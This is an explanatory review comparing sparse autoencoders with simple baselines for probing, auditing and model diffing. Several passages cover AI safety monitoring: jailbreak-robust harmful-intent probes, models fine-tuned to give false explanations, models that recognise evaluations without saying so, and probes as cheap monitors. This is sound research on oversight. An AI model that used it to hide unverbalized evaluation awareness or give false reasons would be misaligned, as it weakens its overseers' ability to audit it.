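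The attention-pooled probe is slightly more complex than an ordinary linear probe because it learns two vectors. Training it is still far simpler than training an SAE. Someone who already has an SAE and wants a quick detector may reasonably prefer to pool its latents, but the result is no longer evidence that the latents are a better starting point than raw activations.

The same doubt applies to Gallifant and colleagues, whose SAE probe used every token while their raw-activation baseline used only one. They note that their results conflict with those of Kantamneni and colleagues, suggest that the task and the method of selecting latents may explain the conflict, and call for further work. Kantamneni and colleagues tested converting latent activations to zeros and ones, and found that it made their pooled SAE probes worse. However, they used the highest activation of each of 128 latents,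 whereas Gallifant and colleagues summed the activations of each latent in the whole dictionary. Neither team compared a probe that sums and then binarizes the whole dictionary with an attention-pooled baseline.

### Harmful intent under new jailbreaks

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the negative results that Chanin cites. They tried to detect whether a user wants help with something harmful, even when the request is disguised. They trained probes on one set of jailbreaks and tested them on others. They also added instructions that make a harmful-looking request innocent, such as asking only how many words a dangerous question has. The test prompts came from different sources and used different innocent instructions, such as converting the question to capital letters.

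The training set had about 4,000 examples, and the test set with new jailbreaks had 3,850. An ordinary linear probe on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma-2-9B reached an AUROC of 1.0 on the original kind of data and 0.999 on the new kind.

The SAE probes did worse than the linear probe. The best single latents scored below it. Probes on five or more latents were almost perfect on the original type of data, but their performance dropped more than the linear probe's when the jailbreaks changed. Smith and colleagues had expected the reverse, because they thought a probe with few inputs would pick up fewer accidental patterns.

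To give SAEs a fair chance, the team further trained the public SAEs on conversations in which the model replied, since the original training had not included any. This helped but did not close the gap. The team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation to see how much useful information the SAE loses. The lost information seemed to matter little on the original kind of data, where the loss in AUROC was only about 0.002. It mattered more on the new jailbreaks, where the loss was 0.048 with the public SAE and 0.039 after further training.

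The linear probe scored nearly perfectly, so SAEs could at best have tied. The experiment therefore couldn't have revealed an advantage even if SAEs have one on harder problems. It does show that, on a task that matters for safety, they failed to match a method that needs little compute. Smith and colleagues also mention a study by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour.

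The team decided to make SAE research a lower priority, "at least for the short term", and to work on other approaches. They say the probing results alone would not have justified this. They also cite known flaws in SAEs and the negative results of Kantamneni and colleagues, of Farrell and colleagues on unlearning, and of Wu and colleagues on steering. They stress they have not given up on SAEs and expect them to remain useful in some situations.

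These studies share authors, so they are less independent than their number suggests. Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda co-wrote both the DeepMind report and the paper on 113 datasets, and Arthur Conmy, who also co-wrote the report, worked on the unlearning study. But the DeepMind team had trained and released the Gemma SAEs, so it had reason to hope they would work.

### Objections to the tests

Kantamneni and colleagues chose layer 20 because the baselines did best there. A concept might correspond to one clear latent in another layer but be spread over hundreds of latents in layer 20. This would hurt an SAE probe limited to 16 or 128 latents more than a baseline probe that uses the whole activation. A fairer comparison would include each method at several layers. However, Gallifant and colleagues tested SAE probes at layers 9, 20 and 31 of the same model, and layer 20 usually gave the best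 results. It was therefore a reasonable choice for SAEs on average, though it may have been a bad one for particular tasks.

The limit of 128 latents may matter more. SAE probes improved on almost all the datasets as Kantamneni and colleagues raised the number of latents to 512, the most they tried, so their main tests may understate how well SAE probes can perform. But the original argument for SAE probes was that using only a few meaningful inputs would prevent overfitting and make the classifier easy to read, and much of that argument no longer applies to a probe on thousands of latents.

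Kantamneni and colleagues accept that SAE probes might win with more work, but argue that the baselines deserve the same effort. The pooling results support them, since one new baseline removed most of an apparent advantage. They used only logistic regression for the SAE probes, compared with five methods on raw activations. This probably made little difference, because logistic regression was most often the best of the five.

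Better SAEs might also change the result. Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, all on the smaller Gemma-2-2B. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

In reply to the DeepMind report, Sam Marks, who co-wrote SAEBench, raised the broader objection that even a perfect SAE might not help a probe generalise.

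### Finding faults in datasets

SAE probes have one advantage that AUROC doesn't measure. The latents they take as input often come with descriptions, so a researcher can look at which ones a probe uses and notice problems with the data.

One of the 113 datasets asks whether a person or ChatGPT wrote a text. A single latent reached an AUROC of 0.82, but it was mostly active on full stops and other punctuation. Kantamneni and colleagues found that the ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space. A probe could therefore do well without learning anything about style.

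They then looked for the same fault without an SAE by running the ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and listing the tokens it scored highest. These were also mostly punctuation, so the simple method would have exposed the problem too.

CoLA, a widely used dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, gave a similar result. One latent seemed to respond to bad grammar, and many sentences where it disagreed with the labels looked mislabelled. For example, CoLA labels "He will can go" as grammatical. The sentences where an ordinary probe disagreed most strongly with the labels also looked mislabelled, and one of them was among the latent's disagreements too.

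To check, Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority verdict disagreed with CoLA's label on 25% of them. An earlier check with human judges had found 13% disagreement. The models' figure may be higher partly because the prompt given in the blog post also required correct punctuation. Subhash and Josh say the results depended on the prompt's wording.

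On the sentences that the language models flagged as mislabelled, the single latent matched the models' judgments much more often than the ordinary probe did. But the two had about the same accuracy over all the sentences, so the latent must have done worse on the correctly labelled ones. The latent is useful for finding suspicious labels, but it doesn't classify grammaticality more accurately overall.

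In the Anthropic experiments, the SAE probe used a latent for academic formatting instructions, such as a request for 2,000 words, as evidence that a prompt was harmless. Bricken and colleagues wrote three endings that activated this latent and attached each to 300 harmful prompts. Both the SAE probe and the probe on raw activations then classified almost all of the 900 resulting prompts as harmless. For comparison, the researchers looked for weaknesses in individual dimensions of the raw activations, which led them to try polite endings such as "Thanks so much for your help!" These had far less effect.

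That comparison also has a weak baseline, because a single number in a raw activation rarely means anything by itself and so is a poor place to look for a weakness. Running the whole probe over a large body of text, as Kantamneni and colleagues later did, might have revealed the formatting problem.

The simple method gives one list of high-scoring tokens for the whole probe, so the most important fault may hide the second or third. An SAE probe splits the decision among latents that a researcher can inspect separately. Kantamneni and colleagues also point out that the tools for SAEs already exist. Neuronpedia, a public website, provides descriptions and example texts for the latents of many SAEs, while each ordinary probe needs a new run over millions of tokens.

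SAE probes helped clean the training data for the linear probe they were compared with. The harmful and harmless training prompts came from different collections, and SAE probes quickly revealed differences in formatting, such as prompts that ended in brackets. Smith and colleagues removed these differences before running their main comparison. Otherwise, the linear probe might have learned them and done worse on new jailbreaks, so SAEs probably contributed to its near-perfect score. Smith and colleagues think they could have found the problems without SAEs, given more time. Researchers could measure how much time SAEs save by timing people as they look for problems in faulty datasets with each set of tools, but none of these teams did.

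## What happens when methods are compared with random controls or with simply questioning the model?

Several common scores for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) fall only a little when researchers randomize the language model or part of the SAE. In a controlled test from 2026, asking a model to explain its decisions worked better than reading its internals, provided the model had learned to explain itself honestly.

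Comparing an SAE with a randomized model helps show what the SAE's score means, though nobody would use a randomized model in its place, as they might use a probe or a prompt. A *random control* repeats a test after replacing something learned with random numbers. If the score barely changes, it didn't depend much on the learning. A *black-box control* gives the same task to a person or program that sees only the model's inputs and outputs. If they do just as well, looking inside the model didn't help. AxBench's word-counting classifier was a black-box control for detection, and it scored within 0.03 of the best method.

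### An older test for saliency maps

Saliency maps highlight the pixels that most affect an image classifier's decision. In an influential random control, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared a trained network's maps with those produced after randomizing either all of its weights or those of a single layer. For the function f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, a gradient-based map is (w₁, w₂), so new weights give a new map. But a method that only traced the outlines in a picture would give the same map for any weights, so it would tell the user nothing about the network.

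*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, reports that guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM produced maps that didn't depend on the model's weights or training data, even though both methods did well on other measures.

A method can also fail a random control on one task and pass it on another, depending on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed on these images because it highlighted the right object for the trained network and gave a visibly different map for a random network.

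### SAEs trained on random models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same idea to SAEs. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three random versions of each:

- the model's own starting weights, from before any training
- random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones
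- the same kind of random weights, but with the trained embeddings, which are the vectors that represent tokens at the input

They also fed the trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, even if it was a repeat, and expected latents from this version to score at chance.

For each SAE, a language model described 100 random latents. It then saw passages with some tokens marked and judged whether the markings fitted the description. In the largest model, the results for trained and random weights overlapped, while the version with random inputs scored near chance. On reconstruction, too, the random models were generally closer to the trained one than to the version with random inputs. (Loss recovered can't make this comparison, because a random model predicts text badly with or without an SAE.)

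Latents from a random model can be easy to describe. One was active on the token "lat", which occurred in "latimes", "superlativeness" and the surname Dovlatov. Others were active on "trainers" or "papers". This is possible because even a random network starts from the same vector each time it reads the same token. Suppose the input is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz, where most entries of z are zero. Multiplying it by a random matrix W gives:

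Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but z is the same short list, so an SAE can still find it. Real layers do more than multiply by a matrix, but in toy experiments Heap and colleagues found signs that small random networks preserve this sparse structure and may even strengthen it. They did not establish which effect explains the results in Pythia.

One measure did separate trained models from random ones. If pₜ is the share of a latent's activity that falls on token t, the entropy of the latent is:

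H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

A latent that is active only on "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active on four different tokens has an entropy of 2. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models. It was generally lower in the random models, whose latents did not become more complex with depth. Some latents in the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model were active on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions well, but in its random versions, latents active on many tokens tended to match theirs badly.

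A good description score therefore shows that a label fits, but not that the model learned the concept. A "baseball" latent in a random model may respond only to the word "baseball". A latent that also responds to passages about innings and home runs that never use the word would be evidence that the model learned the concept.

The result doesn't hold everywhere. Heap and colleagues note that an earlier study of one-layer transformers found a clear difference between trained and random models, and their random versions of the smallest Pythia models also scored relatively low. Another earlier study found that SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that text differs from chess because concepts in text often go with rare words, while a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare. They tested only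 one family of language models and don't claim that SAEs learn nothing extra from trained models.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomized the SAE instead. They built three controls and trained the remaining parts as usual:

- a random decoder, with directions that never change
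- a near-random decoder, with directions that can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting points
- a random encoder, which can learn only the threshold for each latent

The scores below are for one SAE design on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 160 latents active on average. The last row shows what a useless SAE would score.

| | Variance explained | Probing with one latent (accuracy) | Editing facts |
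|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Near-random decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |
| No information | 0 | 0.5 | about 0.5 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their controls match fully trained SAEs. Their abstract gives probing scores of 0.69 for the controls and 0.72 for the trained SAEs, and editing scores of 0.73 and 0.72. But the 0.69 comes from the random decoder, which did badly at editing, and the 0.73 comes from the near-random decoder, which was six points behind at probing. Choosing the best control for each metric makes the controls look better, just as the same kind of selection can make a new method look better.

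The raw editing scores also make the gap between the trained and random SAEs look smaller than it is. Half of the score in this test, RAVEL, comes from leaving other facts unchanged, so an edit with no effect scores 0.5. The trained SAE scored 0.220 above that, the SAE with a random encoder 0.141 and the one with a random decoder 0.054. At layer 19, all the SAEs scored about 0.5, trained or not, so the test couldn't have shown a difference there.

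The term "near-random" can also mislead, because training can still turn each latent a long way towards something meaningful. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can reach a similarity of about 0.6 to any target, while a random direction in this model typically has about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which allows a similarity to the target of only about 0.3. The editing score fell to 0.681 and the probing score to 0.637, so much of the performance survived.

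Descriptions and probes depend on when each latent is active, which the encoder was free to learn in both decoder controls. The random encoder is therefore the stricter control for those metrics. It had the lowest probing score in the table, and only about 30% of its latents had a description score above 0.7. The average description score was 0.90 for the trained SAE and 0.88 for the near-random decoder. So description scores did distinguish a trained encoder from a random one.

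Korznikov and colleagues compared a trained SAE with a control 30 times across two language models, using three random seeds for each comparison. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on variance explained, in 21 on probing and in 20 on editing. Three seeds are too few to conclude that the SAE and the control performed equally in the remaining cases. The 2.9-point probing gap between the trained SAE and the random decoder is also smaller than the 3.5 points that Chanin found necessary for a trustworthy difference on this kind of test.

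The controls show that reaching a probing score of 0.69, or an editing score of 0.64, takes much less learning than a reader might assume. A paper on a new SAE should therefore report both its raw score and how far that score exceeds those of such controls. Korznikov and colleagues propose their controls for this purpose, and describe their results as a criticism of current evaluations rather than a verdict against SAEs.

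They also tested SAEs on artificial activations, each built by combining about 20 of 3,200 known directions. One design, BatchTopK, explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the known directions had a close match in its dictionary. TopK SAEs found 99.9% of the known directions. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, TopK found 43% and the other three designs found 7% to 9%, almost all of them common ones. But TopK's success did not carry over to Gemma, where its randomized versions were as competitive as those of other designs.

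### Questioning the model

An auditor who both talks to a model and inspects its activations may not know which of the two revealed the answer. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark to separate their contributions. It uses 720 fine-tuned copies of Gemma-2-2B, each with a hidden rule for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to buy a car. Each rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of the ten input fields, such as colour and horsepower.

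The models came in three equal groups. One learned only to answer yes or no, another also learned to give the true reason, and the third learned to give a false reason that cited only fields the rule did not use.

Every agent received the same ten random inputs with the model's answers, and at most one further source of information. GPT-5.1 used these to guess the rule, and GPT-4.1 applied the guess to the other 90 inputs. To question a model, Zhong and colleagues started its reply with its own answer and "because", then let it continue. The table shows the percentage of answers that each agent predicted correctly:

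| Added to the ten examples | No explanation learned | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| SAE latents | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Gradients measure how much a small change to each field would affect the model's preference for yes over no. Relevance patching is a related method that scores each field. The logit lens turns a middle layer's activations directly into scores for words. Circuit tracing follows the influence of learned features from layer to layer.

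Questioning the model beat every other method when the model gave true explanations, but did worse than the ten examples alone when the explanations were false. The gradient-based methods gained about 3 to 5 points over the examples when explanations were absent or false. SAE latents and the logit lens stayed within about a point of the examples alone in all three groups, and circuit tracing was sometimes about two points worse. These results are for the best version of each kind of tool out of 18 agents tested, so poor settings are unlikely to explain why some tools failed.

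A better black-box control would have narrowed the gap. Zhong and colleagues also ran a simple program that samples decision trees consistent with the ten examples and takes a vote among them. It scored 77.1, 76.3 and 78.5 in the three groups, about the same as gradients, and in the last group it almost equalled relevance patching. The program had an advantage because it was built for rules that are decision trees, and a real auditor would not know that the rule took that form. But its results suggest that GPT-5.1 could have got more from the examples, and that some of the apparent gain from gradients was available without looking inside the model.

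Gradients did add information about which fields mattered. On models without explanations, relevance patching identified the fields in the rule with an F1 score of 78.4, compared with 68.0 for the voting program and 61.6 for the examples alone. Much of this advantage disappeared in the final predictions because the agent also had to find the right thresholds, such as the horsepower above which the model outputs yes.

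The number of examples matters as well. With only three, relevance patching led the examples alone by about 10 points on models with absent or false explanations, and the lead shrank as the agents received more. A team can make a tool look more useful by allowing the black-box control fewer questions. Zhong and colleagues give a general limit on what a tool can add for the best possible predictor:

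gain in accuracy ≤ √(I/2)

Here, I is the information, in nats, that the tool's output carries about the model's answer beyond the examples and the explanation. If I is 0.02, the gain is at most 0.1, or 10 percentage points. If the examples and the explanation already contain everything the tool's output reveals about the answer, I is 0 and the tool can't help.

To find out why most tools failed, Zhong and colleagues examined the scores each one gave to the fields in the car models. Whether the rule used a field accounted for 56% of the variation in scores from relevance patching, but only 2% for the logit lens and 0.1% for the SAE agent. Which field was being scored accounted for 47% of the variation in the logit lens scores, so they mostly reflected what the input was about and revealed little about how the model decided.

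The public SAEs were trained on the original Gemma, before anyone had fine-tuned a rule into it, so their dictionaries may have had no latent for the rule. SAEs trained on the fine-tuned models might do better. Pando uses a small model, explicitly named fields and randomly chosen questions. Zhong and colleagues consider these conditions favourable, so they find the failures worrying for real audits.

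### The choice of test model

A planted rule may also be easier or harder to find than something a model learns in ordinary training. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in *The Model Organism Lottery*. A *model organism* is a model trained to show a particular behaviour so that researchers can study it. The team made 61 from two models with about a billion parameters each, using seven training methods and three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

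They then tried to uncover the quirks with four techniques. One was the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Success varied widely between models with the same quirk, and the ranking of training methods by how easily their quirks were found changed with the quirk, the technique and the base model. Just regenerating the training data for one quirk made it harder to find. Changing the order of the training data had little effect, so random variation in training probably doesn't explain these differences.

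The most realistic method added the quirk during a stage of the model's original training. Activation oracles identified these quirks only 10.8% of the time. Their success rate was 16.3% on models that had learned a quirk by imitating another model organism's outputs, compared with 41.1% on the directly trained models. A technique tested only on easy organisms could therefore look far better than it would on others with the same behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues also tried SAEs, but found so little valid signal that they left them out of the main results.

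The choice of layer is another reason for doubt. Szablewski and colleagues report each technique's results at the best of two or three layers, which they chose using scores that depend on knowing the quirk. An auditor who doesn't know the quirk can't choose a layer that way, and AxBench's steering scores showed how much the layer can change a comparison. The strongest results also generally required comparing the model with the original, which an auditor may not have.

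Szablewski and colleagues included a black-box control, in which a language model that didn't know the quirk read samples of each organism's ordinary answers and guessed what was unusual. It mostly failed, and they excluded a group of models where it did moderately well. This makes it less likely that their tools succeeded only because the quirk was plain from the text. But the prompts avoided the subject of the quirk, and an auditor who could ask about dinner might soon notice a quirk involving Italian food.

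Questioning also has limits when an auditor wants to know what a model recognized at a particular moment. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute on whether Claude models notice that they are being tested. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. However, it mentioned being tested without prompting only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. An auditor who only read transcripts might therefore conclude that the newer model notices less, even though questioning suggests it notices more. Neither measure shows what the model recognized while it was answering, and the question itself may prompt the recognition.

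Donnelly and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model to add the symbol § to its answer when it recognizes an evaluation, without mentioning the evaluation in words. They tested ten linear probes, 22 readouts from a refined logit lens and several activation oracles, but none reliably predicted the symbol from earlier activations.

The prompt alone might better predict whether the model adds the symbol. When the system prompt told the model that it belonged to a family that uses the symbol, the model added it to more than 99% of its answers on two standard test sets, MMLU and TruthfulQA. The rate was below 20% on 13 of the other 14 test sets. A classifier that only checks whether a prompt looks like an exam question could therefore do well across these test sets, and a tool that reads activations should have to beat it.

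## When is a simple baseline the wrong comparison?

A simple baseline is the wrong comparison when it can't do what the new method is claimed to do. For example, a probe can detect baseball once someone decides to look for it, but it can't suggest baseball as something to look for. Defenders of SAEs often make this point, and it is a good one. But a claim of discovery needs a baseline too, and when researchers compared an SAE with a language model on the same discovery task, the two did about equally well.

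### Concepts nobody asked for

In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues sort the uses of SAEs by whether the concept is an input, as in detection, steering and unlearning, or an output, as in discovery. In discovery, a researcher starts with a question, such as what makes people click on a headline, and the method has to supply the concept. The concept may be a familiar one, such as surprise, but the researcher may not know in advance that headlines about surprise attract more clicks.

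Peng and colleagues argue that this distinction explains the conflicting results on SAEs. The large negative studies all began with named concepts, which many other methods can also act on. Fewer methods can produce a list of candidates to search. An SAE's labelled latents form such a list, which is varied but still manageable in length.

A latent's mistakes also matter less in discovery than in detection. Suppose a baseball latent is inactive on a third of the posts about baseball. A detector that relies on it will miss those posts. But if a researcher uses the latent to form the hypothesis that posts about baseball get more replies, they can test it by labeling the posts for baseball without the latent, so its gaps don't affect the test.

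Their main evidence comes from two projects. In one, researchers at Anthropic studied a language model as it wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". A learned feature for "rabbit" became active before the model started the second line, which then ended in "rabbit". This suggested that the model plans its rhymes, and experiments that changed the model's features confirmed it. The case shows that learned features can reveal planning, but not that another method would have missed it.

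The other project, *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (2025), did include rival methods. Movva, Peng and colleagues looked for concepts that predict the popularity of headlines, the party of speakers in the US Congress and the ratings in restaurant reviews. They trained an SAE on text embeddings, vectors that each summarise a whole text, and used a regression to select the latents that best predicted the outcome. A language model then described each selected latent, and each description became a hypothesis.

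This works only if the description predicts the outcome nearly as well as the latent does. For an outcome between 0 and 1, Movva and colleagues measure prediction by the separation S, which is the difference between the average outcome with and without the concept (or with the latent active and inactive). They prove that:

S(description) ≥ S(latent) − (1 − m)/q

Here m measures how well the description fits the latent. It is either how often the latent is active when the concept is present or how often the concept is present when the latent is active, whichever is smaller. The term q is either the share of texts without the concept or the share of texts where the latent is inactive, whichever is smaller.

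Suppose 60% of the headlines that activate a latent are popular, compared with 40% of the rest, so S is 0.20. If m and q are both 0.95, the share of popular headlines must differ by at least 0.147 between those that match the description and those that don't. If m falls to 0.80, the bound drops below zero and no longer guarantees a difference, but a researcher can still test the description itself.

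On the three real datasets, 45 of the SAE's 60 hypotheses were statistically significant, compared with at most 24 for any of the three baselines. Some of the baselines used a language model to propose hypotheses, and the SAE method was more than ten times cheaper than those. This is the best evidence that Peng and colleagues offer, though the same five people wrote both papers. It also concerns SAEs as tools for analysing text, and an SAE trained on embeddings of headlines can help explain what readers click on without explaining how a language model works.

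*Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (2026) develops a similar view. Topic models are older methods that find recurring themes in unlabeled documents, and the paper derives the SAE's training objective from one of them. If latents are themes rather than directions for steering, it is less surprising that they do better at discovery than at control. Topic models would then also be an obvious baseline for discovery, and Movva and colleagues did compare their method with one.

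### The right rival for discovery

A language model can read two sets of texts and describe how they differ without anyone naming a concept first. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with this approach in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. They used Llama 3.3 70B only to read the texts, and recorded which of about 61,500 labelled latents were active in each one. They then found the latents whose frequency differed most between the sets and had a language model summarise them. For the baselines, a language model compared texts in pairs, and the researchers summarised or clustered the differences it found.

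The SAE's hypotheses identified bigger differences on average than those of the language-model baselines, which cost two to eight times as much. One of the SAE's findings was that Grok-4 clarifies ambiguous questions more often than nine other leading models. The SAE's hypotheses also held up better than the baselines' when Jiang and colleagues compared one model with many others, but about equally well in simpler comparisons.

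In another test, they hid ten texts with unusual combinations, such as baseball rules explained in slang, among 990 ordinary ones. The SAE method recovered the combinations, while a language model found them only with some orderings of the texts. However, the SAE method produces a long list of pairs of latents that someone has to look through, and the researchers already knew which pairs they wanted. They asked the language model for at most ten correlations. A baseline that let the language model propose hundreds and then checked each one would have been closer to the SAE method.

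In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) improved both the language-model baseline and the SAE method, then compared them again. One change let the SAE method take the user's prompt into account. Each method saw two models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts and produced hypotheses such as "Model A uses more tables". A language model then checked the hypotheses on 500 new prompts.

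They also changed the scoring. Jiang and colleagues had scored a hypothesis by how much more often the behaviour appeared in one model than in the other, but this number mixes two things. Let f be the share of prompts on which the hypothesis applies to one model more than the other, and a the share of those on which it picks the right model. The difference is then:

difference = f · (2a − 1)

A hypothesis that applies to 10% of prompts and is always right scores 0.10, the same score as one that applies to every prompt and is right 55% of the time, barely better than chance. Kempf and colleagues therefore reported coverage (f) and accuracy (a) separately, and had language models rate how interesting and how abstract each hypothesis was.

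They tested three pairs of models:

| Comparison | What the methods found |
|---|---|
| Qwen model before and after training on risky financial advice | Both found the harmful advice. Only the language-model method noticed that answers had shrunk from about 496 tokens to 68. |
| Gemma model before and after training to assume that the user is a woman | Both missed the assumption and found only side effects, such as shorter answers. |
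| Two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Both found more tables in the newer version. Only the SAE method explicitly reported more mathematical notation. |

Across all three, the methods were about equal on frequency, accuracy and interest. The language-model method produced more abstract descriptions of differences. For the Gemini models, it produced the description "uses tables to present organized and structured information" for the newer version, while the SAE method detected more pipe and hyphen characters, which Markdown uses to make tables. Someone who wants to know how a model's behaviour has changed will usually prefer the more abstract description, though the more specific one may be preferable for finding a formatting fault.

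The result weakens the discovery argument but doesn't refute it. Kempf and colleagues compared models only in pairs, whereas the SAE did best when Jiang and colleagues compared one model with many. The measures Kempf and colleagues used also left out cost, and they scored only the hypotheses each method produced, so they couldn't count differences that both methods missed. Neel Nanda, who helped write the earlier paper in favour of SAEs, also worked on the Kempf paper.

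Both methods also share the limitation that they didn't look inside the models being compared, since the SAE was part of the reader. Kempf and colleagues found that the Gemma model never stated its assumption about women in their data, and suggest that access to its activations might have revealed it. Discovery with SAEs would have the most to offer in such cases, since a language model that reads only text can't use activations. But this advantage hasn't yet been shown, and Barez and colleagues consider it unclear whether current methods of looking inside models are good enough to find the failures that behavioural tests miss.

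### Does sparse probing test SAEs?

On the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Marks raised a different objection to DeepMind's negative result on detecting harmful intent. Marks argued that probes on a few latents test whether a classifier copes better with new situations when it depends on a small number of sensible concepts, which isn't really a test of SAEs. The classifier might not cope better even if SAEs found a model's concepts perfectly.

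A thought experiment makes the point clearer. Imagine an ideal SAE that finds every concept the model uses at some layer, gives each one its own latent, and reconstructs every activation without error. The activation x is then a sum of concept directions dᵢ at levels zᵢ, and an ordinary linear probe with weights w computes:

w · x = z₁(w · d₁) + z₂(w · d₂) + …

The ordinary probe already gives a weight to every ideal latent, even though nobody has identified them. The SAE can help only by making good weights easier to find from limited data. This could be a large advantage if harmful intent is a single latent. But if harmful intent is the sum of 100 independent and equally important concepts, such as threats, names of chemicals and evasive phrasing, a probe limited to 16 of them produces a score that has a correlation of only √(16/100), or 0.4, with the full sum. With enough examples, an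 ordinary probe can use all 100 and easily outperform the limited probe, even if the SAE represents every concept correctly.

A member of the DeepMind team replied that SAEs should still be useful for tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. If linear probes work and SAEs don't, that counts against SAEs on practical grounds. The team member would have been satisfied if the SAEs had done slightly worse than the probe, but thought the size of the gap suggested that they had failed to find the right concepts. The team member also acknowledged that harmful intent may not be a single concept in the model, as in the thought experiment.

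The two sides are partly judging different claims. Losing to a baseline at sparse probing is good evidence against using SAEs as detectors, but weak evidence about whether their latents match the model's concepts. However, Smith and colleagues found that probing the SAE's reconstructions worsened performance on new jailbreaks. This does count against the SAEs themselves, because an ideal SAE would have caused no drop.

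Marks also described a test he would consider fair, in which a person reads the latents' descriptions and decides which ones a classifier may use. He and his colleagues had used this approach to stop a classifier of professions from relying on gender, without any labelled data that isolated gender. A gender probe would be the wrong baseline for a method that works without such data, because the probe needs it for training. Deleting gendered words is a baseline that doesn't need it, and Marks acknowledged that this worked well. He concluded that the task was easier than he had thought, but still expected his approach to matter where labels are hard to get. Another participant in the discussion doubted that such cases would arise if people put as much effort into creating data as into interpretability.

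Marks thinks that when a method that has nothing to do with interpretability beats SAEs, people should usually lower their estimate of how much interpretability is needed at all. He counts a linear probe as such a method if people use it only as a classifier and never examine its direction.

### When the claim is about cost

A less accurate method may still be the better choice if it uses far less compute. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, using probes that flag conversations in which a language model's response could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. They trained the probes on activations from layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B as it processed synthetic conversations, then tested them on six other datasets, mostly of text written by people. They compared the probes with language models of 1 billion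 to 70 billion parameters that were either prompted or fine-tuned to do the same task.

The best probes combined information from all the tokens and had an average AUROC above 0.91. They did better than the 1-billion-parameter models and some models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, but worse than a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model and the largest prompted models. The gap was clearer when only 1% of harmless conversations were flagged. At that rate, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes conversations and the best language model caught 55%.

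Neither figure is good enough for a monitor that works alone. Among a million conversations of which 1,000 are high-stakes, the probe would correctly flag 430 and the language model 550, and each would also raise 9,990 false alarms. But the probe needs about a millionth of the compute, because the monitored model has already computed the activations, while the rival has to read the whole conversation itself. (Anyone who has only the text would first have to run a model to get activations, and most of the saving would disappear.)

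McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend using the probe as a filter. It scores every conversation and passes those with the least certain scores to a language model, whose scores are then averaged with the probe's. With the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model, this matched the AUROC of running the model on every conversation, while running it on only 40% of them. The combination fell slightly short of the prompted 70-billion-parameter model's best result but used much less compute.

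One of McKenzie and colleagues' comparisons favours the probes. The probes overtook the best prompted model after extra training on a few examples from the same sources as the test datasets. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that the fine-tuned models did not get these examples. They were more careful with the prompted baseline, whose prompts they optimised heavily. Other researchers had found some probes ahead of prompting on GPT-4o, and McKenzie and colleagues attribute the difference in results partly to this optimisation and partly to their test data, which differed more from the training data.

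The argument about saving compute is sound, but here it helps ordinary probes more than SAEs. An SAE needs the same activations as a linear probe and then has to run its encoder, so it takes more compute to detect a concept. It can save compute in discovery, where one pass through the SAE checks a text for thousands of concepts. McKenzie and colleagues also point out that someone must decide in advance which concepts a probe should monitor, and may overlook an important one. An SAE could help identify concepts for a probe to monitor.

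### A task that favoured SAEs

*Sieve* (Karvonen, Pai et al., December 2024) reported that SAEs had beaten the baselines on a real task. The company Benchify was using language models to write fuzz tests, which feed unusual inputs to a program to find bugs. Benchify didn't want the tests to contain regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text, but the models kept writing them.

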